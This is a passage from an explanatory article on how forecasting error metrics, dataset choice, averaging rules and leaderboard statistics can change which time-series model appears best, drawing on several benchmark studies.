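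"Percentage error" can mean the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), but some papers report the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual values. Forecaster A has a MAPE of 75% and a WAPE of 3.9%. A reader who took both figures for the same measure would think that A's error had fallen by a factor of 19.

*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found both problems when comparing the pretrained forecaster TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series. On one type of series, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, 2.36%, and TimesFM-3 was second with 2.80%. On MASE, the classical method AutoARIMA ranked first at every series length from 48 values upwards. Another type contained many zeros, which made the MAPE undefined for every series, so that type dropped out of the MAPE comparison.

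### Which conversions work

Taking the square root of an MSE over one set of forecasts gives the exact RMSE. An MAE converts into a WAPE if the reader knows the average actual value, and into a MASE if the reader has the training data and knows *m*. An RMSE converts into R² if the reader knows the standard deviation of the test series, because R² = 1 − (RMSE/standard deviation)².

Converting RMSE to R² requires the standard deviation of the test series. An RMSE of 4 gives an R² of 0.36 on a series with a standard deviation of 5, and 0.99 on one with a standard deviation of 40. A model with a reported R² of 0.99 on a large region's load may therefore have the same RMSE as a model that scores 0.36 on a steadier series. R² is still a fair way to compare models on a single test set, because the standard deviation is the same for all of them.

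There is no formula for converting an MAE into an RMSE. The MAE only sets limits:

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √*n* × MAE

Forecaster B is at the lower limit because all its misses are equal. Forecaster A is at the upper limit because it has only one miss. With four forecasts, an MAE of 3 means the RMSE is between 3 and 6. With a year of hourly forecasts, it could be anywhere from 3 to 281.

A reader could narrow this range by assuming a distribution for the errors. The RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE under a normal distribution and about 1.41 times under a Laplace distribution, which has more large errors. These ratios differ by 13%, which is more than the gap between most competing models.

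Borrowing the ratio from another model on the same data doesn't solve the problem either. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, print an illustrative results table for three unnamed methods from 2025. It includes these errors for forecasts 720 steps ahead on ETTm1, a dataset of 15-minute transformer readings:

| Method | MSE | MAE | RMSE divided by MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
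| A | 0.439 | 0.439 | 1.51 |
| B | 0.466 | 0.431 | 1.58 |
| C | 0.453 | 0.438 | 1.54 |

The order on MSE is the reverse of the order on MAE. If a reader had only the MAE for method B and converted it with method A's ratio, the resulting MSE would be 0.423, which is 9% too low and puts B ahead of A instead of behind C.

### Rescaled data

Most neural forecasting papers report errors on rescaled data. The usual rescaling divides each forecast error by the standard deviation of the training data, which divides the MSE by the square of that standard deviation. A raw MSE of 16 becomes 0.16 if the standard deviation is 10 and 0.25 if it is 8. Two teams could get these two results from the same series by training on different shares of it. The second result is 56% higher, although the forecasts are equally good.

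Other rescaling methods give different numbers. Min-max scaling divides by the range between the lowest and highest training values. If the load varies over a range of 50 kilowatts, the same raw MSE of 16 becomes 0.0064. If a single spike in the training data widens the range to 100 kilowatts, the scaled MSE falls to 0.0016.

In *BITS*, a benchmark for series with irregular gaps between readings, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that papers in their field normalise the same dataset in different ways, which makes the MSEs hard to compare. *BITS* uses min-max scaling by default for every model and also evaluates forecasts on the original scale. Yan and colleagues add that errors on normalised data tend to look small and are hard to interpret. Their lowest average MSE on PhysioNet, a set of intensive-care records, is 0.0047, from which a doctor could learn little about how far off a forecast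 heart rate would be.

For a single series, a reader who knows the standard deviation can undo the scaling, and the ranking is the same on either scale. With several series, the ranking can change. Suppose a dataset contains a household whose load has a standard deviation of 1 and a factory with a standard deviation of 100:

| Model | Household RMSE | Factory RMSE | Average MSE, original scale | Average MSE, rescaled |
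|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 50 | 1,250 | **0.25** |
| Q | 0.8 | 40 | **800** | 0.40 |

Q wins on the original scale because the factory's errors dominate the average, but P wins after rescaling because both customers then count equally. Converting one average into the other requires the separate errors for each series, and papers rarely print those for a dataset like Electricity, with 321 clients. Either scale can be appropriate. A grid operator who has to balance the total load would care more about the factory, while a company selling forecasts to individual customers might prefer equal weights.

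Sometimes even the scale of a printed figure is unclear. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say they compute RMSE on rescaled series in *LiveHouse-TS*, a live benchmark that scores forecasts against values published later. But their detailed results include an RMSE of 484 for the price of Bitcoin, which can only be in dollars.

The MASE does not depend on units, but it needs a season length, *m*. A team that sets *m* to 168 hours, for a weekly cycle, gets a different *a* from a team that uses 24, and therefore a different MASE for the same forecasts. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, warn that the choice may not be deliberate, because some evaluation code infers the sampling frequency automatically. An update to the data library pandas can then change both *m* and the published error.

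The MASE is also unreliable when *a* is close to zero. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a Danish hydropower series, one of 47 electricity series, was nearly constant. It raised the average MASE of two neural models across the group to around a million, although the models' typical errors were unremarkable. Comparing ranks across the group gave the same conclusion with and without that series.

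### How often real rankings change

*LiveHouse-TS* contains a reversal in its air-quality group, which consists of one series, the hourly concentration of fine particles in Shanghai. Wen and colleagues tested eight pretrained forecasters and four classical methods on this series. The table shows three of the pretrained models, with their ranks among all twelve methods in brackets.

| Model | RMSE | MAPE | CRPS |
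|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 10.8 (1st) | 31.5% (3rd) | 0.436 (6th) |
| Sundial | 19.2 (8th) | 28.2% (1st) | 0.257 (2nd) |
| Toto-1.0 | 40.7 (12th) | 33.3% (5th) | 0.245 (1st) |

Toto-1.0 ranks last on RMSE but first on CRPS. A few very bad forecasts probably explain its RMSE, since its squared error varied about eighteen times as much between evaluation rounds as TiRex's did. Wen and colleagues also compute the metrics from different outputs, using a model's mean forecast for RMSE, its median for MAPE and its quantiles for CRPS. A few extreme values among a model's simulated futures can shift the mean a long way while barely changing the median.

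The CRPS column calls for some caution because part of the reversal may reflect how the benchmark's software handled the models' outputs. On the Bitcoin series, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, two other pretrained models, have the same MAPE of 1.0%, but Chronos-2's CRPS is eleven times higher (0.112 against 0.010). Quantiles would have to be very far apart to produce such a gap. TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods have similarly high CRPS values on that series. The software constructs the quantiles for models that supply only a point forecast, including several of the classical methods. The disagreement between RMSE and MAPE doesn't depend on these quantiles, and it is also large, with Sundial moving from eighth place to first.

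A single series is also an extreme case. *fev-bench* averages results across 100 tasks and scores each model twice, with MASE for its point forecasts and with a scaled quantile loss, a relative of CRPS, for its distributions. The eight leading pretrained models rank in the same order by win rate on both measures. Further down, the order changes. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network, beats CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the quantile loss but falls behind it on MASE.

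*QuitoBench* (2026) compared MSE and MAE rankings in 232,200 test cases. The overall rankings were highly correlated, and Crossformer came first on both, though some models in the middle of the table moved by up to three places. But the same model had the lowest MAE and the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of individual test cases. *QuitoBench* concludes that its findings do not depend on the metric, which is fair for its overall ranking. The choice of metric matters more to someone who needs a forecast for one particular building, because their situation is closer to an individual test case.

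### Averaging over horizons, series and datasets

A published figure is usually an average of many errors, and it can also depend on how they are averaged. A "24-hour-ahead error" may mean the error at the 24th hour or the average over all 24 hours. If the squared error grows steadily from 1 in the first hour to 24 in the last, the error at the 24th hour is 24, while the average is 12.5.

The exact conversion between MSE and RMSE can also fail when errors are averaged over series. If two series of equal length have RMSEs of 1 and 7, their average RMSE is 4, but the RMSE of all the forecasts pooled together is 5.

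For averages over datasets, the main options are an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean and an average rank. In this invented case, each of them picks a different winner:

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.66 | **1.67** |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | **0.80** | 0.63 | 2.00 |
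| R | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 1.00 | **0.49** | 2.33 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on dataset 3, where errors are largest. The geometric mean multiplies the errors and takes the cube root, so R's fourfold advantage on dataset 1 outweighs its losses elsewhere. The average rank ignores the size of the differences, and P wins because it never comes last. (Average ranks also depend on which other models are in the table.)

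Many benchmarks divide each error by that of a baseline, often the seasonal naive forecast, and then average the ratios. The geometric mean is better for this than the arithmetic mean. Suppose model A has half of model B's error on one dataset and twice its error on another. With B as the baseline, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so A looks 25% worse. With A as the baseline, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 either way. Shchur and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the choice of baseline does not affect a ranking by geometric means, but it does affect the figures themselves. *BITS* divides by the error of GRU-D, a network designed for missing data, so its relative errors are on a different scale from those of *fev-bench*, which uses the seasonal naive forecast.

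*fev-bench* reports both a win rate, which gives the same order as the average rank, and a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the relative errors. The two sometimes rank models differently. On the quantile loss, an ensemble of statistical methods wins more of its comparisons than CatBoost (a win rate of 45.5% against 34.4%) but reduces the error by less on average (a skill score of 20.7% against 23.0%).

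Benchmarks also need a rule for missing results. If a model crashes on a task, *fev-bench* gives it the seasonal naive forecast's error. If a pretrained model has trained on a task's data, *fev-bench* replaces its result with that of Chronos-Bolt. This happened to Moirai-2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks, so a reader who copied its average into another paper would be partly copying Chronos-Bolt's errors. The rule discourages developers from training on the benchmark. To check that it doesn't affect their conclusions, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that other models had trained on, and the order of the remaining models stayed the same.

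### One shared measure or several?

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that the usual measures miss much of what users need. They say researchers in long-term forecasting now compete for tiny reductions in MSE and MAE, while someone planning energy supply may care more about the trend, the seasonal pattern or the decision that follows from the forecast. They want papers to report the average error along with how well a model preserves such patterns and how useful it is for decisions.

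Suppose an electric car draws 10 kilowatts for one hour, starting at six in the evening, and nothing for the rest of the day. One model forecasts a peak of the right size but an hour late, and another forecasts zero all day. The first model misses by 10 kilowatts in two hours and the second in only one, so the first has twice the MAE and MSE, even though only its forecast shows the grid operator that a peak is coming.

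Yan and colleagues show real examples of this kind in US climate records. In one, the network Warpformer had a lower MSE than NeuralFlows, but NeuralFlows followed the rises and falls more closely. NeuralFlows also scored better on dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses the time axis before measuring the distance between two curves. For the electric car, DTW would give the late peak a perfect score, so it would be the wrong measure for a customer whose electricity price changes every hour. Measures of shape also have to suit the purpose of the forecast.

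Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue mainly from examples like these and do not measure how often a lower average error leads to a worse decision. They also acknowledge that shared measures have made results easier to compare. Some evidence suggests that little is lost by using only one measure. Gilpin (2021), in *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, tested 16 models on 131 chaotic systems with eight error measures, including MSE, MAE, MASE and sMAPE. All eight were positively correlated, and the ranking of the models did not depend on which one he used. However, those series are smooth and come from equations, so they lack the zeros, spikes and skewed values that cause the measures to conflict in load data.

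One objection to reporting many measures for the same forecasts, cited in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, is that each measure has a different ideal forecast, so a single set of forecasts cannot be the best possible on all of them. *fev-bench* therefore assigns point forecasts and quantile forecasts their own measures instead of mixing several into one score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends that people who use forecasts disclose how they will judge them, and Gneiting wants that settled before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise, the three forecasters in the earlier example could each choose a measure after seeing the results and truthfully report that they had won.

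## How far does the choice of test datasets decide the winner?

When the leading models perform similarly, the choice of test datasets often decides which one wins. Two teams can use the same tuning, code and metric and still reach opposite rankings because they tested on different data.

### Test datasets as a sample

Someone who reads that model A beat model B on seven datasets usually wants to know which will do better on an eighth, such as the load of their own building. The seven datasets are then a sample from a much larger set of forecasting problems. Suppose A's percentage lead over B varies between datasets with a standard deviation *s*. Over *n* independent datasets, the average lead has a standard error of

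SE = *s*/√*n*

If *s* is 5%, the standard error with seven datasets is 1.9%, so A's average lead has to exceed about 4.6% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Halving the standard error would take 28 datasets.

A longer test period gives a more precise estimate of A's lead on each dataset, but it can't replace more datasets, because the lead varies from one dataset to the next. Closely related datasets also add little evidence. The four ETT datasets come from only two electricity transformers, each with hourly and 15-minute readings, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated datasets would.

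### Picking datasets after seeing the results

The formula assumes that nobody chose the datasets based on the results. Suppose five models are equally good, so each has a one-in-five chance of winning on any dataset. If the developers of one model choose four datasets in advance, they have a 0.16% chance of winning on all four. If they test on 14 datasets and report only the best four, their chance of reporting four wins is about 30%.

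In a study of dataset cherry-picking presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, researchers tested classical and deep learning methods on a broad collection of benchmark datasets, then ranked the methods on smaller selections from it. With only four datasets, the number they found in most papers, 46% of the methods came first on at least one selection and 77% reached the top three. Recent deep learning methods were more sensitive to the selection than classical ones. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

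These percentages show what an author could achieve by deliberately choosing datasets, not how often authors do it. Selection can also happen without bad intent. A team may develop its model on a few familiar datasets and later drop one because the model doesn't seem to suit it, or journals may publish more of the papers whose models happened to win.

### Fourteen datasets and no overall winner

In their 2026 article, Brigato and colleagues tested eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks in the hyperparameter searches. They concluded that slight changes to the set-up or the metric can overturn the apparent progress of newer models. The more detailed figures below come from the article's February 2025 version, for which they trained over 3,500 networks and compared five published models with one of their own.

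Seven of the datasets are standard: the four ETT datasets, Electricity, Weather and Exchange (exchange rates). The other seven are larger and cover brain recordings, air quality, rainfall and pedestrian counts. Brigato and colleagues tuned every model with the 40-trial search described earlier, then trained it with three seeds for each of four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps. To save time on the larger datasets, they used only every hundredth window. They also repeated the search for some models and datasets and mostly got nearly the same errors. The main exceptions were PatchTST on BeijingAir and TimeXer (a transformer designed to use outside variables) on BenzeneConcentration.

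The table gives each model's average MSE over all horizons and seeds. The average rank is based on the same errors, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Model | MSE, all 14 datasets | MSE without MotorImagery | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | **0.570** | **0.483** | **2.93** |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 | **2.93** |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 | **2.93** |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 | 3.21 |
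| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 3.00 |

iTransformer has the lowest average error over all the datasets, 20% ahead of TimeXer. Nearly all of that lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which iTransformer's error was 1.69 and the other models' errors were between 3.65 and 4.59. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks to 0.6%. When each model is scored by its best seed instead of the average of three seeds, TimeXer moves ahead, with an error of 0.473 against 0.477.

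TimeMixer's average error is in the thousands because its 336-step exchange-rate forecasts failed badly with at least one seed. The mean error across seeds was 134,815, while the best seed's error was 1.58. Such a failure has a limited effect on a model's average rank, and the five models' average ranks are almost equal.

Leaving out MotorImagery is also a choice, and it would hide that iTransformer more than halved the error there, which could matter a great deal to someone who forecasts similar signals. Brigato and colleagues recommend looking for more datasets that separate models as clearly. But an average over all 14 datasets makes iTransformer look better in general, which the other 13 barely support.

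They also report that leaving out one forecast horizon at a time produces three different winners. The effect is visible in the average errors on the 13 datasets without MotorImagery:

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 0.505 | **0.483** | 0.486 |
| 96 steps | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.517 | **0.515** |
| 192 steps | 0.529 | 0.533 | **0.503** | 0.506 |
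| 336 steps | **0.460** | 0.496 | 0.474 | 0.476 |
| 720 steps | 0.485 | 0.471 | **0.439** | 0.447 |

Each change of winner comes down to one or two figures. TimeXer gains when the 96-step horizon goes because it had a bad result there on BenzeneConcentration, with a mean error of 0.329 and a best seed of 0.012. DLinear wins without the 336-step horizon because that removes its error of 2.21 on exchange rates. Its error on the same series at 720 steps is only 0.57, against about 1.5 for the other models in the table, and that figure stays in. (The printed results for Electricity repeat some values from other datasets, apparently by mistake. The figures here use the values that the rest of the paper implies, and the winners are the same either way.)

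Some published benchmarks base their analysis on a single forecast horizon. One drew its conclusions from forecasts 336 steps ahead. TFB had results for four horizons but used only those at 96 steps to analyse how dataset characteristics affect accuracy.

Grouping related datasets can also change how dominant a model looks. In one case Brigato and colleagues describe, averaging the four ETT datasets into one result raised a model's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%. For example, suppose a model loses on all four ETT datasets and wins on five of six others. It wins 50% of the ten tests, or 71.4% of seven if the ETT datasets count as one. Because the four datasets come from two transformers, either count is defensible, and researchers could choose the more flattering one without misreporting anything.

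The February 2025 results also show how much room there is for cherry-picking. Each of the five published models ranks first on some set of four datasets:

| Model | Datasets | Places among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | ETTm2, AustraliaRainfall, KDDCup2018, BenzeneConcentration | 1, 1, 1, tied 1 |
| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, PedestrianCounts, Weather | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| iTransformer | MotorImagery, BeijingAir, ETTh1, TDBrain | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
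| TimeMixer | ETTh2, Electricity, BenzeneConcentration, PedestrianCounts | 1, 1, tied 1, 2 |
| TimeXer | Weather, Exchange, TDBrain, AustraliaRainfall | 1, 1, 1, 2 |

None of these selections would look strange in a paper. Most cover several domains, which readers might take as a sign of a thorough test.

The choice of test datasets would matter less if a dataset's characteristics predicted which model suits it. Brigato and colleagues found no support for two rules from earlier benchmarks, that linear models suit data without clear patterns and that models which read all variables together suit data whose variables move together. On exchange rates, which have no clear pattern, PatchTST beat DLinear at 96 steps. But the margin was only 1%, and at 720 steps DLinear's error was less than half of PatchTST's, so the result also depends on the horizon. Brigato and colleagues also compared PatchTST,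 which treats variables separately, with iTransformer, which reads them together, and found no relation between the winner and how similar the variables were.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

To test whether apparent winners are really better, Brigato and colleagues built their own model, iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. Over the 14 datasets, iPatch had the best average rank of six models (3.07) and the second-best average MSE. Many papers would have presented it as the new leading model.

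They then applied the Friedman test, which asks whether several models' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It ranks the *k* models on each of *N* datasets and averages each model's ranks to get R<sub>j</sub>. If all the models are equally good, every R<sub>j</sub> should be close to (*k* + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they spread around that value:

χ² = 12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) × [Σ R<sub>j</sub>² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

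For six equally good models, each model's expected average rank is 3.5 and the expected value of χ² is 5. The actual average ranks ran from 3.07 to 3.71, with a χ² of 1.14. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a spread at least this large about 95% of the time (p = 0.95).

The models may still differ in quality despite this result. With six models and 14 datasets, the difference between two average ranks has a standard error of about 0.71 if the models are equal, so even a gap of one whole place could easily be chance. The test also ignores the size of the errors, so iTransformer's large win on MotorImagery counts no more than a narrow one.

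The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each has the lower error. If the models are equally good, the count should behave like tosses of a fair coin. Brigato and colleagues found a significant difference in one of the 15 pairs they tested, where iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, with a reported p-value of 0.05. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, is 0.057, just above the usual threshold.

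The uneven split between iPatch and iTransformer is more convincing if the comparison was planned in advance. iPatch was designed as an improved iTransformer, so that pair was the natural one to test. Anyone who tests all 15 pairs and reports the most uneven one should expect about one split like this by chance. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, which the four ETT datasets are not.

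### Benchmarks with strong cycles

Test datasets can also mislead when they all share a property that other forecasting problems lack. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of the nine standard datasets for long forecasts, most of which record electricity, traffic, weather or illness. These have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue from the training period into the test period.

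Such a series is roughly the sum of a repeating cycle P(t) and a slowly changing remainder T(t). Once a model has accounted for the cycle, it only has to forecast the remainder, and a small linear layer can often do that. This would explain why SparseTSF does well with fewer than a thousand weights. Real series also contain sudden breaks, changing volatility and relationships that shift over time, which the standard datasets test much less.

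Saqur and colleagues fitted autoregression, a classical statistical method that forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, and compared its errors on the ETT datasets with those of about twenty neural models. The table shows the mean squared error (MSE) averaged over four forecast horizons. TTM, shown here in one of its versions, is a family of small pretrained forecasters, and TimeMixer++ is a 2025 successor to TimeMixer.

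| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | **0.396** | 0.340 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| TTM | 0.403 | **0.332** | **0.340** | **0.252** |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| PatchTST | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |

Autoregression beat TimeMixer++ in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. TTM beat autoregression in 11, but its average error was only about 1.5% lower.

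However, most of the neural models' errors in the table are copied from other papers, so the table is also a cross-paper comparison. The copied PatchTST error on ETTh1 is 0.507, while Brigato and colleagues got 0.414 after tuning. Some of autoregression's advantage over PatchTST is therefore probably due to poor tuning of PatchTST. Replacing the copied figures with those from Brigato and colleagues would not fix the table, because the tests may differ. At 96 steps on ETTm2, DLinear's error is 0.167 in its developers' paper and 0.108 in the paper by Brigato and colleagues. Tuning is unlikely to explain a 35% difference for a linear model.

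The evidence shows that a new model should have to beat autoregression on the ETT datasets. It is weaker support for the claim that cycles are the reason, because Saqur and colleagues show the cycles mainly by plotting one variable from each of five datasets. A direct test would measure how strong the cycle is in many datasets and check whether the gap between neural and classical models grows as the cycle weakens.

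The exchange rates don't fit the explanation well, because they have no obvious cycle, yet Saqur and colleagues cite earlier work in which a naive forecast beat several deep networks on such data. Simple methods may do well on exchange rates because past rates contain little that a larger network could learn. Adding less regular datasets would make a benchmark more representative, but it would not necessarily favour complex models.

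Their other objection is that averaging over very different datasets can reward a model that does well on all of them but is best on none. They illustrate this with an invented contest in running, cricket, soccer and chess, in which one of them, a good all-rounder, outscores Usain Bolt and Magnus Carlsen. An all-round forecaster is useful to someone with thousands of unfamiliar series, but an operator who forecasts one power grid needs the model that is best on that grid.

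### What a leaderboard can resolve

Public leaderboards test every model on the same large collection of datasets, which leaves developers much less room for cherry-picking, but that collection is still a sample. Sikder and Pillutla calculated the smallest difference between models that such a sample can detect, which they call a leaderboard's resolution.

GIFT-Eval tests each model on 97 combinations of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon. It ranks all models on each combination by MASE and sorts them by their average rank. The 97 combinations come from only 28 datasets, four of which contribute eight each, and results on the same dataset tend to rise and fall together. Sikder and Pillutla therefore treat the dataset as the independent unit when they estimate the standard error of the difference between two models. They define the resolution of a pair as

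resolution = (*t*<sub>0.975</sub> + *t*<sub>0.80</sub>) × SE ≈ 3.0 × SE

The two *t* values come from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of datasets. A true difference of this size would be statistically significant at the 5% level in 80% of repeated samples of datasets. A leaderboard's resolution is the median over the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten.

In September 2026, for example, the models in fourth and fifth place on GIFT-Eval were 0.91 rank places apart, with a standard error of 2.24. The smallest gap the benchmark could resolve between them was 6.7 places, about seven times the actual gap. Across the whole leaderboard, the smallest resolvable gap was 6.8 places, while the median gap between neighbours was 0.91. The top ten spanned 11 places, less than twice the smallest resolvable gap. GIFT-Eval would need about 48 times as many datasets, or roughly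 1,340, to resolve the median gap.

That estimate assumes new datasets would vary as much as the current ones. Sikder and Pillutla checked this with 15 models that also appear on fev-bench, using only data from sources that GIFT-Eval doesn't share. The relevant variation was about 25% larger in that data, which would raise the required number by a further factor of about 1.6.

They ran the same calculation on four other full leaderboards. Chronos Benchmark II is a test collection from the developers of Chronos, and BOOM contains measurements from software systems. "Separated" means the test found a significant difference between neighbours, before correcting for testing nine pairs.

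| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution divided by median gap | Neighbouring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 28 | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| fev-bench | 39 | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |

After a correction for multiple tests, even the one pair of models that differed significantly on GIFT-Eval no longer does. The top and bottom models can still be far apart, and the average ranks are exact for the benchmark's 28 datasets. The calculation is about whether the order near the top would hold for another, equally reasonable choice of datasets.

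More submissions make the problem worse because they put more models in the same range without adding data. By November 13, 2026, GIFT-Eval listed 170 entries, up from 128. The resolution had grown to 17.3 rank places and the median gap had shrunk to 0.48, so the ratio between them had risen from 7.5 to 36.

### How an unrelated model can reverse a ranking

With an average rank, a new arrival can change the order of two older models that nobody has rerun. In this invented case, models A, B, P and Q are already on a leaderboard when N joins:

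| Dataset | Order before | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, P, Q, B | A, P, Q, B, N |
| 2 | B, A, P, Q | B, N, A, P, Q |
| 3 | B, A, P, Q | B, N, A, P, Q |
| **Average rank of A** | **1.67** | 2.33 |
| **Average rank of B** | 2.00 | **2.00** |

A leads B until N arrives and finishes between them on two datasets. Neither A's errors nor B's have changed, but B now leads.

Sikder and Pillutla replayed the histories of four leaderboards and counted how often this happened in the top ten. They found 43 reversed pairs, in 31 of 226 updates. GIFT-Eval had 20 of the pairs, TIME had 13, Chronos Benchmark II had 8 and fev-bench had 2. Visitors to the sites would not have seen all of them. TIME sorts models by a geometric mean, and its 13 reversals occurred in a separate column of ranks. GIFT-Eval sorted by a different metric until August 2025, and 4 of its 20 reversals happened before then.

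An update in September 2026 added three entries from unrelated organisations to GIFT-Eval and reversed the order of three existing ones. The average ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent went from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15. Someone could also cause such a change on purpose. Sikder and Pillutla tested 128 existing entries, one at a time, by adding a near-copy with every error a millionth higher, and the top ten changed order in 42 cases.

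A geometric mean of errors relative to a fixed baseline avoids this, because each model's score depends only on its own errors. But a single dataset can still dominate the comparison, much as MotorImagery did in the averages of Brigato and colleagues. In 28 of the 45 pairs of models in GIFT-Eval's top ten, one dataset, usually the solar one, accounted for more than half of the estimated variance in the difference between the models. Ranks limit that influence, because even an enormous error can only put a model last on that dataset.

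The number of models that might be the best also depends on which of the two rules is used. Under the average rank there are three, counting the leader, that the test cannot rule out as the best. Under the geometric mean there are 16 or 17, depending on the test, and one of them is TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that anyone can download. The top ten entries in the displayed ranking all select or combine several forecasters, and nine of them declare no code for reproducing their results. A user who chose the first-ranked system could therefore be unable to rebuild it, although the data don't clearly show that it forecasts better than TimesFM-3.

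### Are BOOM's 2,554 series independent?

BOOM is the only one of these leaderboards that separates every neighbouring pair in its top ten, but that result assumes that its 2,554 series are independent, which they may not be. Series that measure similar software systems can share daily patterns, and a single fault or surge in traffic can affect many of them at once. If the series move together, they provide less evidence than their number suggests, as do GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations.

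Sikder and Pillutla therefore repeated the calculation with the series in larger groups:

| What counts as one source | Number of sources | Resolution divided by median gap | Neighbouring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each series | 2,554 | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| Series of the same domain and type | 36 | 1.35 | 6 of 9 |
| Series of the same domain | 23 | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

Grouping by domain may be too strict, because two series in the same domain don't necessarily move together, and one domain contains 44% of the results. The true resolution is probably between the first and last rows. Even the strictest grouping separates five pairs, more than any other leaderboard, so BOOM's ranking is more reliable than theirs for the kind of data it contains. But all of that data comes from monitoring software, and a model that leads on it may not lead on household electricity use.

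## Can figures from different papers be corrected after the fact?

No correction applied after publication makes errors from separate papers fully comparable. The three main options are to divide each error by that of a simple baseline, adjust for differences between studies by regression, or copy each rival model's error from the paper whose authors tuned that model. Each option accounts for some differences between papers but leaves others, which can change the errors by more than the gaps between models.

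### Dividing by a simple baseline

If *e* is a model's MSE and *b* is the seasonal naive forecast's MSE on the same test, the relative error is *r* = *e*/*b*. Switching from kilowatts to watts multiplies *e* and *b* by a million and leaves *r* unchanged. However, a model with a ratio of 0.4 in one paper is not necessarily better than a model with 0.7 in another if the datasets differ.

Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear model to eight datasets under one protocol, so their results can be used to test whether figures can be corrected after the fact. The model maps the last 720 values to the next 96, and they solved for its 69,120 weights directly. The baseline forecast repeats the last day's values, except on exchange rates, where it repeats the last value.

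| Dataset | Baseline MSE | Linear model MSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.217 | 0.385 | 0.32 |
| Electricity | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.41 |
| Weather | 0.317 | 0.168 | 0.53 |
| ETTm2 | 0.263 | 0.162 | 0.62 |
| ETTh2 | 0.391 | 0.271 | 0.69 |
| ETTm1 | 0.423 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| ETTh1 | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.73 |
| Exchange | 0.081 | 0.084 | 1.04 |

The ratios for Traffic, ETTh1 and Exchange all come from the same model. If three papers had reported them under different model names, the Traffic model would have looked more than twice as good as the ETTh1 model, and the Exchange model would have looked useless. For Traffic and ETTh1, the division makes the comparison more misleading, because the model's raw errors on those two datasets differ by only 3%.

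The ratio depends on how well the baseline suits the data. On Traffic, a baseline forecast made late on Friday repeats Friday's rush hours through the weekend, while the linear model sees 30 days of history and can learn the weekly pattern. Its ratio there is probably low largely because the baseline is weak. On exchange rates, the last value is so hard to beat that even an excellent model may not achieve a ratio far below 1. The ratio also changes with the horizon. At 720 steps, it falls to 0.66 on ETTh1 but rises to 0.55 on Electricity.

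Solar forecasters have used such ratios for years. Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, collected 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio, here calculated from RMSEs. The papers used three baselines: persistence, which repeats the latest value; smart persistence, which also adjusts for the sunlight expected under a clear sky; and a mix of smart persistence and the long-run average. With other factors held constant, scores against plain persistence were 11 to 52 percentage points higher than scores against the mix, depending on the horizon, and scores against smart persistence were 9 to 27 points higher.

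For forecasts up to an hour ahead, skill also varied by climate. Compared with temperate climates, it was about 8 points higher in snowy climates and 20 points lower in polar ones. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that the gap between a good model and the baseline widens where the weather is harder to forecast. They recommend correcting for climate even when papers report skill scores.

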